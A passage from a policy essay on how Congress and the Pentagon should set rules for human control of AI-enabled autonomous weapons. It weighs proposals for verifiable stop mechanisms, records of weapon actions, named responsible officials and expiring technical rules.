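Rounds's point is also much weaker for rules about responsibility. Obama's Pentagon adopted the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2012, and it has remained in force under two more presidents while the technology changed greatly. A rule that someone must be able to stop a weapon won't become obsolete when a better model comes out. If faster weapons make the rule harder to follow, Congress should decide openly whether to give it up.

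Senator Gallego, a Democrat, is more concerned with how officials revise the rules. He wants them to work through the consequences before they change anything. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published six questions that he asked Hegseth to answer by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and how many people it had assigned to reducing civilian harm in its autonomous warfare group. An official could answer both in a few days without delaying any weapons. Perhaps the best case for deliberation is that some of the most useful questions take very little time to answer.

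Horowitz thinks Congress should put into law the central role of people in decisions to use force. This suggests a sensible division of work in which Congress would specify who is responsible, what the Pentagon must report and which few decisions AI may never make, and the Pentagon would decide how many plans to sample or how often to retest a drone.

A law can repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying very much. A precise definition, such as ten minutes per target, would be worse, because ten minutes is far too long for an incoming missile and possibly too short for a building next to a school. Congress can avoid both problems by requiring things an inspector can verify: a working way to stop the weapon, a record of what it did, and a named person who had the authority to stop it.

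Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. This would answer much of Rounds's objection. But if Congress were deadlocked, the safeguards would lapse without a vote. An expiry date is therefore better suited to technical requirements and waivers than to the basic rule that a person must be able to stop the weapon.
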